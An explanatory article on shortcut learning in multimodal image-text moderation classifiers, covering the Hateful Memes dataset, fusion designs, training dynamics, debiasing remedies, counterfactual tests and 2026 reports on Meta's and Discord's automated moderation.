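# Shortcut learning in multimodal content classifiers and whether external knowledge reduces it

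## What image-text moderation classifiers do and what counts as a shortcut

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a platform break its rules. Classifiers, programs that take a post and output a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful", do much of this work. A multimodal classifier takes the post's image and text together. Developers usually train these classifiers on posts labelled by people, and the training favours any pattern that predicts the label, even one that has no bearing on whether a post does harm. Machine-learning researchers call a decision rule based on such an irrelevant pattern a shortcut. One proposed remedy is to give the classifier information from outside the post, such as facts about the people and symbols in it or evidence from the web. This information can raise a classifier's test score without removing its shortcuts, so higher scores and reduced shortcut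 use need separate evidence.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with a meme that puts the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. Neither the sentence nor the photograph is insulting on its own, but together they are. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the sentence a compliment again, while keeping the skunk and changing the text to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a remark about animals. The original meme is mean rather than hateful because it attacks no particular group, but a hateful meme can work in the same way.

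A classifier that treats the word "smell" as the sign of an insult would correctly flag the skunk meme, but it would also wrongly flag the rose meme and the remark about skunks. It would miss another of the paper's examples, "look how many people love you" over a picture of a tumbleweed. The skunk and rose memes have identical text, so any rule based on text alone gives both the same label, which is wrong for one of them. For real hate speech, Kiela and colleagues give "black" and "white" as words that a system might accidentally associate with the hateful label.

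### From post to decision

A typical classifier starts with two encoders, one for images and one for text. These are neural networks that turn an input into lists of numbers that later stages compare and combine. Kiela and colleagues tested two image encoders, ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that supplied features of the whole picture, and Faster R-CNN, an object detector that supplied features of separate regions. Their text encoder was BERT, a language model. If a meme's words are part of the picture, software has to extract them before the text encoder can process them.

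The next stage, fusion, combines the two streams. In late fusion, one classifier scores the image, another scores the text, and the system averages the scores. An intermediate approach joins the image and text features into one list and passes it to a small additional network. Early fusion lets the features interact inside one larger network, so a word's effect on the score can depend on the picture beside it. A threshold turns the final score into a label. Depending on the label, the platform may remove the content, restrict it or queue it for human review.

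Late fusion can't classify some sets of memes correctly, whatever scores it gives their captions and pictures. Let *a* be the score for "love the way you smell today", *b* the score for "look how many people love you", *s* the score for the skunk and *t* the score for the tumbleweed. The system flags a meme when its two scores add up to more than some threshold *T* (averaging only halves both sides). To catch both mean memes, the first caption with the skunk and the second with the tumbleweed, it needs *a* + *s* > *T* and *b* + *t* > *T*. A tumbleweed has no smell to joke about and a skunk has little to do with crowds, so suppose that swapping the pictures makes both memes harmless. Leaving them unflagged requires *a* + *t* ≤ *T* and *b* + *s* ≤ *T*. Adding the first two conditions makes *a* + *b* + *s* + *t* greater than 2*T*, but adding the other two makes the same sum at most 2*T*, so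 no set of scores can satisfy all four.

The results from Kiela and colleagues fit this. On a test set where guessing gets 50 percent right, their text-only classifier reached 62.8 percent and late fusion reached 63.2 percent, so adding the image barely improved accuracy. Their best early-fusion model reached 69.5 percent. The absolute numbers for these 2020 models are long out of date, but the point about structure still holds. Early fusion lets a model represent the right rule, though training may not find it.

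An operator can instead use a vision-language model, a large general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. The operator puts the written policy into the model's instructions and asks whether a post violates it. A trained classifier holds the rule only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing the policy generally means relabelling posts and training again. With a vision-language model, the operator can edit the policy text. The text can also state exceptions that a trained classifier would have to infer from scattered examples, such as the exemption for attacks on terrorist groups in the definition of hate speech that Kiela and colleagues gave their annotators. A vision-language model given the whole policy can still take a shortcut and base its answer on a surface cue. If the operator also trains it on past moderation decisions, it differs much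 less from the older kind of classifier.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules would have fitted the original images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so no test on images with the same layout could have shown which rule the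 network had learned.

In moderation, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when its cue no longer predicts the true label. The true label depends on which rule is the intended one, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is subjective. For moderation, the platform's policy is the best available standard.

Noise is a different problem from shortcut learning. Some posts carry wrong labels, and a small sample contains accidental patterns. A rule that fits this noise works on the training posts but fails on new posts from the same source, which Geirhos and colleagues class as overfitting. An ordinary held-out test reveals overfitting, but a shortcut passes that test. Some label noise is probably unavoidable in this field because people disagree about what is hateful. When Kiela and colleagues had a new set of trained annotators label their final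 test set, the annotators agreed with the official labels 84.7 percent of the time.

Not every simple cue is a shortcut. Kiela and colleagues removed memes containing slurs from their collection because the text alone settles such cases. If a policy bans a slur outright, a classifier that flags every post containing it is applying the policy correctly and doesn't need the image. The same rule becomes a shortcut if the policy lets people quote the slur to condemn it, because the classifier then wrongly flags those posts. So showing that a classifier relies on one half of the post doesn't prove it has learned a shortcut. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which multimodal models favoured one input and neglected the other, but this does harm only if the neglected input would have changed the right answer.

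Social bias and shortcut learning overlap but are not the same. A classifier that flags any post mentioning a particular religion, because such mentions often accompany hate in its training data, has a shortcut and treats members of that religion unfairly. A classifier that relies on a meme template or a watermark may have a shortcut that disadvantages no social group. A classifier can also be biased without a shortcut. If annotators consistently judge one group's jokes more harshly, it can reproduce their labels faithfully everywhere, so no test would find cases where the cue and the label disagree. Geirhos and colleagues likewise link some, but not all, fairness problems to shortcuts. Their example is an Amazon hiring tool that was trained on past human decisions and favoured men. Even without applicants' names, it could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

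The hiring tool also shows how a model can come to rely on a second cue when the first is removed. Zhao and colleagues studied a related effect by training image classifiers on pictures in which the background, an added watermark, or both predicted the label. On test images where these cues no longer predicted the label, the models trained with watermarks did best, followed by those trained with both cues and then those trained with backgrounds. They conclude that removing one shortcut may leave a model relying more heavily on a stronger one. A remedy for the "smell" problem therefore needs testing on other cues too.

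### Two tasks and the scores that researchers report

Detecting harmful memes is one of the two tasks that most of the relevant experiments address. The classifier has to determine whether the picture and text together attack someone, and the answer often depends on what a symbol means or who a person is.

The other task is spotting misleading image-caption pairs. For example, a genuine photograph of a flooded street can have a caption that correctly describes the flooding but names the wrong city and year. Detecting the error requires facts from outside the post, so a classifier that sees only the post may have nothing but plausibility to judge by. Outside information is much more obviously useful here than in the skunk example.

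Researchers in both areas often report macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of posts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of posts in the class that get the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes. The averaging matters when harmful posts are rare. If 50 posts in 1,000 are harmful and a classifier labels them all harmless, along with the other 950, its accuracy is 95 percent, but its macro-F1 is about 0.49 because its F1 is about 0.97 for the harmless class and 0 for the harmful one.

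Macro-F1 corrects for class rarity but not for shortcuts. Detecting shortcuts depends more on where the test posts come from. An in-domain test uses posts from the dataset the model trained on, while an out-of-domain test uses a dataset from another source. A shortcut usually still works on in-domain test posts because they share the training posts' accidental patterns, so a method that strengthens a shortcut can raise in-domain macro-F1. In an out-of-domain test, the cue may no longer predict the label.

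### Five aids, and which of them bring in anything new

Researchers have tried five main ways to help these classifiers. Only some of them supply external knowledge in the strict sense, meaning information used in the decision that comes from outside both the post and the classifier's weights.

| Aid | Example | External knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar labelled posts | Other animal memes, with the labels people gave them | Yes, if the posts are new to the model; hardly, if they come from its training set |
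| Background facts | An encyclopedia entry on the foul-smelling spray of skunks | Yes, if they come from a source outside the model |
| Web evidence | An older news page with the same flood photograph | Yes |
| Image-reading tools | A transcript of the words in the picture, or the description "a skunk on grass" | Mostly no: they restate the post |
| Written reasoning | The model writes out why the compliment is an insult, then gives a label | No: it draws on the post and the model's weights |

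Similar posts retrieved from the training set count as external knowledge under the definition because they are stored outside the weights, but the classifier has already learned from them. If "smell" was associated with insults in training, a search for posts similar to the rose meme may return insults about smell, all labelled as insults, and push the classifier towards the mistake it would have made anyway. Newly labelled posts from other sources could correct it.

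It is not always clear whether background facts and image tools count as external knowledge. A model that generates the fact that skunks stink from its own training has added nothing from outside, even if its output resembles an encyclopedia entry. A tool that transcribes text or lists objects only converts the post into another form, while one that identifies a politician from a face adds knowledge from the tool's own training. If written reasoning alone improves a classifier, the knowledge was already in the model, so the result is not evidence that retrieval helps.

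### Moderation in 2026

Platforms are now moving from trained classifiers to language models. In March 2026 Meta began a shift towards what its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes as AI-first enforcement, in which people write the policies and AI systems take over more of the work of applying them. Meta promised to switch only where the new systems consistently beat its existing ones in all of its tests. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have since replaced about half of all human review requests, and that Meta expects them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. These models were trained partly on past decisions by human reviewers, so they can pick up regularities in old labels much as a trained classifier does.

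In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers, on average, and caught 10 percent more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the figures come without an explanation of the method, the languages or what counted as an error. Even if the figures are right, they are averages. A system can make fewer errors overall and still make most of them on posts with a particular word or symbol, as it would if it relied on a shortcut.

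One Meta insider said that the models still remove or hide harmless content and that oversight is insufficient for so quick a rollout, according to a Financial Times account also summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Infobae reports that staff who spoke to the Guardian in November said the systems misread context, especially outside English, and that their speed spreads each fault to more users. These complaints are compatible with shortcut learning but do not establish it. Meta's systems combine language models with older filtering and classification algorithms, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), and a wrongful removal could come from either. Published test results would help. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews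 Meta's moderation decisions, asked for them in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* and wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

Between May and early July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,200 users over harmless images. Discord's chief technology officer attributed about 200 of the bans to grid-like images and about 8,000 to other benign ones, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. A shortcut based on grids could therefore explain only a small part of the total, although users complained of bans for posting chessboards, game textures and inventory screens.

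PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) quotes Discord as saying that its system matches uploads against known harmful material and sometimes produces false matches. A person was supposed to check each match, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records that a bug turned temporary upload restrictions into bans and kept accounts locked after they were cleared. One Reddit user suggested, though Discord has not confirmed, that the matching used perceptual hashing, which shrinks an image to a coarse greyscale pattern and records how bright each square is relative to its neighbours. Two unrelated images with a similar layout of light and dark could then match.

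Origo, a Hungarian news site, reports that other users had a different theory, that Discord's AI tools had become sensitive to grids because people had used grids to disguise prohibited images. A trained detector that behaved this way would have a shortcut in the full sense. But according to Discord, the false matches came from comparison with a database, which requires no learned link between grids and a harmful label.

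## Why training on labelled posts produces shortcuts

To train a classifier, developers choose a loss function, which scores how badly the classifier does on one labelled post. They then adjust the weights to make the average loss over all the training posts as small as possible. For *n* posts, they minimise

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the image and text of post *i*, *yᵢ* is its label, *θ* stands for the weights and *f* is the classifier's output. The usual choice for ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent and 2.30 at 10 percent, so confident mistakes cost the most.

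This formula doesn't include the reason for a label. Suppose the word "smell" appears in every mean meme in a training set and in none of the harmless ones. A classifier that only checks for the word can then give the same output on every training post as one that works out how the caption fits the picture, so the two have the same average loss. Only a post on which they disagree, such as the rose meme, can distinguish them.

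Real training sets usually contain some posts like that, and the surface cue can still win. Take a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, in which a surface cue agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. The relation between image and text determines the label, but the model reads that relation correctly only 80 percent of the time. Assume that, for posts with either label, the two kinds of error are independent. The log-odds that a post is harmful are then a simple sum:

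log-odds = ln(0.9/0.1) × *s* + ln(0.8/0.2) × *r* = 2.20*s* + 1.39*r*

Here *s* is +1 if the surface cue points to "harmful" and −1 if it points to "harmless", and *r* is coded the same way for the relation as the model reads it. The weights ln 9 and ln 4 give the lowest average loss. When the two inputs disagree, the classifier favours the surface cue's label by 0.81, which gives that label a probability of 69 percent. The relation therefore changes the classifier's confidence but never its answer.

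This classifier is right on 90 percent of posts like the training posts, and no other rule using the same two inputs does better. Relying on the relation alone would give 80 percent accuracy and an average loss of 0.50, twice the combined rule's 0.25, so training favours the combined rule. If the cue then becomes equally common in harmful and harmless posts, the classifier keeps following it and its accuracy drops to 50 percent, while the relation alone would still give 80 percent. The classifier's average loss rises to 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting a 50 percent probability of harm for every post, because it still makes confident predictions from a cue that no longer distinguishes harmful posts from harmless ones.

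### Where the misleading cues come from

Some cues enter the data when researchers collect the posts. Harmful posts are rare in ordinary feeds, so researchers may search for them by keyword or hashtag. If the harmful posts come from searches for hostile hashtags and the harmless ones from a general feed, a classifier can separate the classes by hashtag alone. If both come from the same search, the search term can't separate them, but other features of the topic might. Many meme datasets cover a single topic. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) lists collections devoted to COVID-19, US politics, the Russia–Ukraine war and the LGBTQ+ movement. Within one topic and period, a slogan can appear mostly in posts with one label without being a reliable sign of harm elsewhere.

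*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) documented an accidental cue of this sort in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, and its average predicted probability of "carton" rose from below 0.1 percent to more than 7 percent.

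A weaker version of the same shortcut appears in CLIP, which was pretrained on an enormous number of captioned web images and serves as the encoder in many meme classifiers. Adding the watermark to images of real cartons raised CLIP's accuracy on them by 12 to 16 percentage points. A moderation classifier can therefore inherit a shortcut from pretraining, before it is trained on any labelled posts.

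Recurring public figures and templates also create shortcuts. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) describes Harm-P, the US politics dataset, as mainly targeting politicians such as Trump and Obama. If most memes showing one politician have the same label, a classifier can label most of them correctly by recognising the face. The paper also reports many duplicate memes across the dataset's training, validation and test portions, so a classifier can get some test memes right by memorising them during training.

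*Labels or Input?* (Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee, 2025) lists templated combinations of image and text among the known artefacts of the Hateful Memes dataset, which Kiela and colleagues built for their challenge. It also reports that most of the dataset's hateful memes have a hateful caption but a picture that is not hateful. A rule based on text alone therefore classifies many of them correctly, even though the dataset includes harmless variants meant to defeat such rules.

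Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, examined false alarms from VisualBERT, an early-fusion model trained on this dataset. One was a meme captioned "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries", and they traced the error to the word "Islamic". Another joked about ordering a dishwasher and receiving a sandwich maker, with a woman in the picture. The words "dishwasher" and "sandwich" pushed the score towards "hateful", and the dataset does contain hateful memes that call women dishwashers. The first case is more convincing, because the dishwasher joke arguably repeats the sexist stereotype and its "not hateful" label may be the mistake. Two selected examples can't show how common such errors are.

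Annotators can add their own patterns to the labels, for instance by marking every hostile-sounding mention of a religion as hateful without studying the picture. Using a model as the annotator may only replace these patterns with different ones. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rate memes for hatefulness from 0 to 9. Human evaluators agreed with 92.5 percent of the ratings in a sample of 200, but most of the disagreements involved indirect or context-dependent hate, for which a classifier most needs correct labels.

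Even a correct yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show why the post was labelled that way. When the skunk meme comes with the label "mean", training can strengthen the link between that label and the word, the animal, the font or the combination, depending on which reduces the loss. A finer scale doesn't solve this, because a rating of 8 doesn't identify the decisive word or object either. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2, a vision-language model, its best weighted F1 (an average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size) was 63.3 with the 0-to-9 ratings and 67.3 with the original yes-or-no labels.

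Sharma and Patil's dataset, MemeCF, does record reasons. It contains 9,895 memes from six existing collections, each with an explanation and a note on whether the decisive cue is in the text, the image or both. However, their proposed classifier learns from the class labels alone, and they use the notes for analysis. Their results therefore don't show whether training on reasons would reduce shortcuts.

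### Which cues training learns first

The example with 90 and 80 percent assumes that training finds the best possible weights. In practice, the order in which a network learns its features also matters, because learning one feature can prevent it from learning another.

Training usually works by gradient descent. At each step, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the average loss, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. With cross-entropy loss, the size of each post's effect on the classifier's score is one minus the probability already given to the correct label. The effect is 0.5 when that probability is 50 percent, but only 0.01 when it is 99 percent. Suppose a classifier learns early on that "smell" goes with insults. The insults containing that word soon reach 99 percent, and their effect falls to a fiftieth of what it was, so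 the classifier learns little more from the posts that could have shown it how the caption relates to the picture.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and analysed a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature slowed the learning of the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) showed that a small change to the data can trigger the effect. They trained a network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods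 (techniques meant to limit overfitting) made no difference.

They also proved a result for two features. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the strengths of the features in the training data as the network represents it, and let *z*₂ be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0

which means that strengthening feature 1 weakens the response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss and two classes when feature 1 is the stronger and the two features partly share the same examples. The proof treats the output as a linear function of the weights, an approximation suited to very wide networks, although their experiments found the effect in ordinary networks too. Starvation can even be useful. If the stronger feature remains reliable on new data, ignoring weaker ones can prevent overfitting.

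Exceptions such as the rose meme should interrupt this process, since a classifier that relies on "smell" gets them wrong, and these errors keep causing large updates during training. But a large network can memorise the exceptions one by one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) points out that such networks can fit their training data perfectly, including the unusual groups, and still do poorly on new examples from those groups.

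A link between image and text is also harder to learn than a cue in either one alone. A single word can affect the score as soon as the text encoder recognises it, while the skunk joke requires a text feature, an image feature and a connection between them. Whole inputs, or modalities, can compete in the same way. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in video. A network given only the pictures reached 72.6 percent accuracy, while one also given the sound reached 71.4 percent. The larger network could have matched the smaller one by ignoring the sound, but training didn't produce that solution.

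Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting. The audio part of the network started to overfit sooner than the visual part, so no single training schedule suited both. When they gave each modality its own loss and weighted the losses by how well each part was generalising, accuracy rose to 75.8 percent. The audio therefore contained useful information that the network had not used under ordinary joint training.

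*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically how a late-fusion network can learn one modality and neglect the other. In its model, the random starting weights leave one encoder slightly better aligned with the useful features of its modality. Early in training, the larger an encoder's alignment is, the faster it grows. If the growth rate is proportional to the square of the alignment, for example, two encoders that start at 0.011 and 0.010 differ about tenfold by the time the first reaches 1. The first encoder then accounts for the training examples, and the other barely learns. A modality with a stronger signal is more likely to be learned, but the random starting weights can still cause the network to learn the weaker one instead.

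Huang and colleagues also derived how much this competition between modalities raises the error rate. Suppose that 5 percent of images and 20 percent of texts don't contain enough information to determine the class, and that the joint network relies on images for 70 percent of classes and on text for the rest. Its error rate is then about 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent, nearly twice the 5 percent error of a network trained on images alone. These results apply to simple encoders trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help avoid the problem because it gives each encoder good features in advance, so their theorem is weaker evidence about classifiers built on CLIP or on large vision-language models.

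### Missing knowledge and failed combination

A classifier may use a shortcut because the post lacks the fact needed to determine its label, as with the flood photograph whose caption names the wrong city. It can only memorise associations from such posts, for instance that captions naming a certain city are often false. In *MemeFier*, Koutlis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2023) similarly argue that, without outside knowledge, a trained model classifies hateful memes purely by learned correlations between image and text. They point to the Hateful Memes exemption for attacks on terrorist groups, which a classifier can apply only if it has information about which groups those are.

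In other cases the model has all the information it needs but doesn't combine it. It may recognise both the compliment and the skunk and still base its answer on the words, because it learned during training to rely on the text more than the image. The same post can cause either kind of failure, depending on the model. The meme doesn't state that skunks stink, and a small classifier trained from scratch may not have learned it. A large vision-language model almost certainly has, so if it misses the insult, it more likely failed to combine the text with the image.

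External knowledge directly addresses only the missing facts. In the example with two cues, it would help the model read the true relation correctly more than 80 percent of the time. If retrieved facts raise this to 85 percent and the classifier is retrained, the relation's weight rises from 1.39 to 1.73. This is still less than the surface cue's 2.20, so every decision stays the same. At 95 percent, the weight is ln 19 = 2.94. The relation then determines the decision whenever the two cues disagree, and accuracy is 95 percent whether or not the surface cue is informative. Real classifiers use many cues of varying strength, so the change would be more gradual, but a classifier given a modest amount of useful knowledge can still rely mainly on a shortcut.

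If a classifier fails because it doesn't combine its inputs properly, a retrieved fact is one more input to combine, and may even become a new surface cue. The "external knowledge" in MemeFier consists of a face-analysis program's guesses about the gender, race and age of the people pictured. Removing these guesses lowered the system's AUC on Hateful Memes from 80.1 to 78.7 percent. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.) The guesses may help the classifier work out whom a meme attacks, but they don't identify which groups are terrorist organisations. They could also lead it to associate a particular race with hate, and a better in-domain score doesn't rule that out.

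### Remedies that use no external knowledge

Developers can also change the training itself. One approach gives more weight to posts on which the shortcut fails. In a version that Zhao and colleagues describe, researchers first train a model that sees only the suspected shortcut. They then train the main classifier to minimise

(1/*n*) × Σ (1 − *bᵢ*) × ℓ*ᵢ*

where ℓ*ᵢ* is the main classifier's loss on post *i* and *bᵢ* is the probability that the shortcut-only model gives to the correct label. In the example with two cues, *bᵢ* is 0.9 on the 90 percent of posts where the surface cue is right and 0.1 on the other 10 percent. The total weights of the two groups are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal. The cue is now as often wrong as right by weight, so its best weight in the classifier falls from ln 9 to ln 1, which is zero, and the relation decides. In-domain accuracy drops from 90 to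 80 percent, so a developer looking only at the benchmark would reject the improvement.

Published results show a milder form of this trade-off. Zhao and colleagues studied such reweighting in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They report that accuracy rose from 61.5 to 69.2 percent on a test where words shared by the two sentences are misleading, but fell from 83.4 to 81.2 percent on one of the ordinary tests.

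Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss on whichever predefined group has the highest loss. For the "smell" shortcut, the four groups could be harmful and harmless posts with and without the word. Sagawa and Hashimoto found that group DRO fails in large networks if developers adopt it without other changes, because a network that has memorised its training data has almost no training loss in any group. Combined with strong regularisation or early stopping, it improved accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks. Someone must first identify the shortcut and sort the training posts by it.

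Another approach adds counterfactual examples to the training data. In a text counterfactual, two memes share an image but have different text and different correct labels. Singh and colleagues approximated this by selecting hateful memes whose pictures were harmless, having GPT-4o-mini write neutral captions for them, and using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to render new memes with similar pictures. Adding the resulting 2,479 harmless memes to the training data raised the weighted F1 of Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, from 69.6 to 71.3 on Hateful Memes.

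This is weak evidence of reduced shortcut use. Each score has a margin of about 1.8 points, the extended training set was also larger, and the researchers tested the models only in-domain. BERT, which processes only the text, gained 2.5 points from the same additions, and it can't have done so by combining text and image better. Every added meme is also both harmless and machine-made, so a classifier could learn a new shortcut by treating a machine-made look as a sign that a meme is harmless.

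Removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, as adding a second surface cue to the two-cue example shows. A meme template that agrees with the label 85 percent of the time would have a weight of 1.73, compared with 2.20 for the first cue and 1.39 for the relation. Any two of these inputs outweigh the third, so the classifier follows the majority. On posts where the template no longer predicts the label but the first cue still does, accuracy is 85 percent. If developers neutralise the first cue, the template outweighs the relation whenever the two disagree, and accuracy on those posts falls to 50 percent.

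Li and colleagues showed this effect with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a network must tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95 percent of the time, independently of each other. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when these cues match the wrong type of car.

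| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the damage from a misleading object, and correcting for the object alone doubled the damage from a misleading background. Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' method, trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each on images altered to disrupt a different cue. Another component estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. Developers have to know in advance which types of shortcut to disrupt, which is harder with memes than with images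 built to contain exactly two types.

MiMu, Zhao and colleagues' method, doesn't need such a list. It trains one model with an extra penalty for confident errors, then trains a second model to imitate the first while masking random parts of the second model's attention, so that it can't rely on one region of the input. On photographs with added watermarks, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 80.2 percent with misleading backgrounds and from 73.6 to 80.4 percent with misleading watermarks. These experiments offer only indirect support for using MiMu in content moderation, because they tested images and text separately.

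The results for text were also mixed. One test involved judging whether two questions mean the same thing, using pairs chosen so that shared words are misleading. MiMu raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23.2 to 54.6 percent, but accuracy on pairs with the same meaning fell from 85.2 to 69.8 percent. Part of the gain therefore came from answering "different" more often.

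## Tests that swap or remove the image or the text

Researchers can check whether a classifier uses both the image and the text of a post by changing or removing one and comparing the predictions. For example, replacing the skunk with roses in a meme captioned "love the way you smell today" turns an insult into a compliment, so the correct label changes. A classifier that gives both versions the same label has either ignored the picture or given it too little weight.

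### The design of the Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues built such swaps into the Hateful Memes dataset. They filtered more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States down to about 46,000 candidate memes. Annotators then looked for a stock photograph that could replace each meme's picture without changing the meaning, and rebuilt the meme with it. This solved a licensing problem and reduced accidental visual cues, such as differences between meme-making tools. Other annotators rated the rebuilt memes for hatefulness. For each hateful one, the team looked for the smallest change to the picture or the caption that would make the meme harmless.

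Changing the image creates an image counterfactual, a pair of memes with the same text but different images and different correct labels. Changing the text and keeping the image creates a text counterfactual. Kiela and colleagues call the harmless versions "benign confounders", and their "image confounder" is a meme with a new image. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "image confounder" for pairs that share an image and differ in text. In that paper, a good result on image confounders shows that a model can handle changes to the text.

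The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40 percent are hateful only when the image and text are combined, and 10 percent are hateful because of the image or text alone, nearly always the text. Another 20 percent are harmless memes with a changed caption, 20 percent are harmless memes with a changed image, and 10 percent are unrelated harmless memes.

Each kind of pair exposes only one kind of shortcut. A rule that reads only the text gets one meme wrong in every image counterfactual pair, but it can get both right in a text counterfactual pair because their captions differ. The test set therefore limits the accuracy of text-only rules, but they can still do better than guessing. If every harmless meme with a changed picture has its hateful original in the test set, these pairs make up 40 percent of the memes. A text-only rule gets half of them right and could get all the other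 memes right, for a total accuracy of 80 percent.

The best classifier in 2020, which used both the image and the text, reached 69.5 percent, well short of the human annotators. The image-only classifiers reached 52 to 53 percent, little better than guessing. The best classifier scored almost seven points higher than the text-only one, which suggests that it used the image to some extent, but the overall score doesn't show how often.

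The training set has a different mix. Lippe and colleagues count 1,750 memes in it that are hateful because of the image or the text alone and 1,300 that are hateful only when the two are combined, so it favours text-only rules more than the test set does.

The swaps also neutralise some words better than others. Kiela and colleagues counted the most frequent words in the validation and test sets. They found "dishwasher", "black" and "white" both in memes that are hateful only when picture and caption are combined and in the harmless versions with new pictures, so these words alone are poor predictors there. "Muslims" is among the most frequent words in memes whose picture or caption is hateful on its own, but not among those in any harmless group. If a caption is hateful with any picture, a new picture can't make the meme harmless, so swapping pictures can't break the link between such captions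 and the label. This may partly explain why VisualBERT wrongly flagged the meme about goat meat in "Islamic countries".

For the final round of a competition based on the dataset, the organisers added a second test set of 2,000 memes. About a third are harmless memes that they chose because VisualBERT misclassified them. No meme in the set is hateful because of its image alone or its text alone. Lippe and colleagues came fourth, with an AUC of 80.5 percent, by combining several copies of UNITER, another early-fusion model.

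All of Kiela and colleagues' swaps turn a hateful meme into a harmless one. Sharma and Patil also give examples of the reverse, such as replacing a single phrase with "the mosque" to turn a harmless meme into an implied threat against Muslims. Another of their examples is a hateful meme with the caption "you can hide but you can't run" over a picture of an elderly woman with limited mobility. They suggest replacing her with a younger woman in the same pose and setting, so that a classifier can't use the pose or setting to tell the two versions apart.

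### Measuring how much each half contributes

Removing an input is simpler than finding a good replacement, though the result is harder to interpret. A separately trained text-only classifier shows how much the captions reveal about the labels, but not how a multimodal classifier uses them. Blanking the picture in a multimodal classifier gives it an input unlike its training data. Removing the text input may still leave the classifier with access to the text, because a meme's words are usually part of the picture and some image encoders can read them.

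Attribution methods try to divide the credit for a single prediction among its inputs. One approach uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and were designed to split a group's winnings fairly among its players. In a classifier, the players are pieces of the input, such as words and patches of the picture. For *n* pieces, the Shapley value of piece *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

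where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other pieces, |*S*| is the number of pieces in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the classifier's output when it receives only those pieces. The formula gives the average change in the output when piece *i* joins, over all possible orders in which the pieces could be added.

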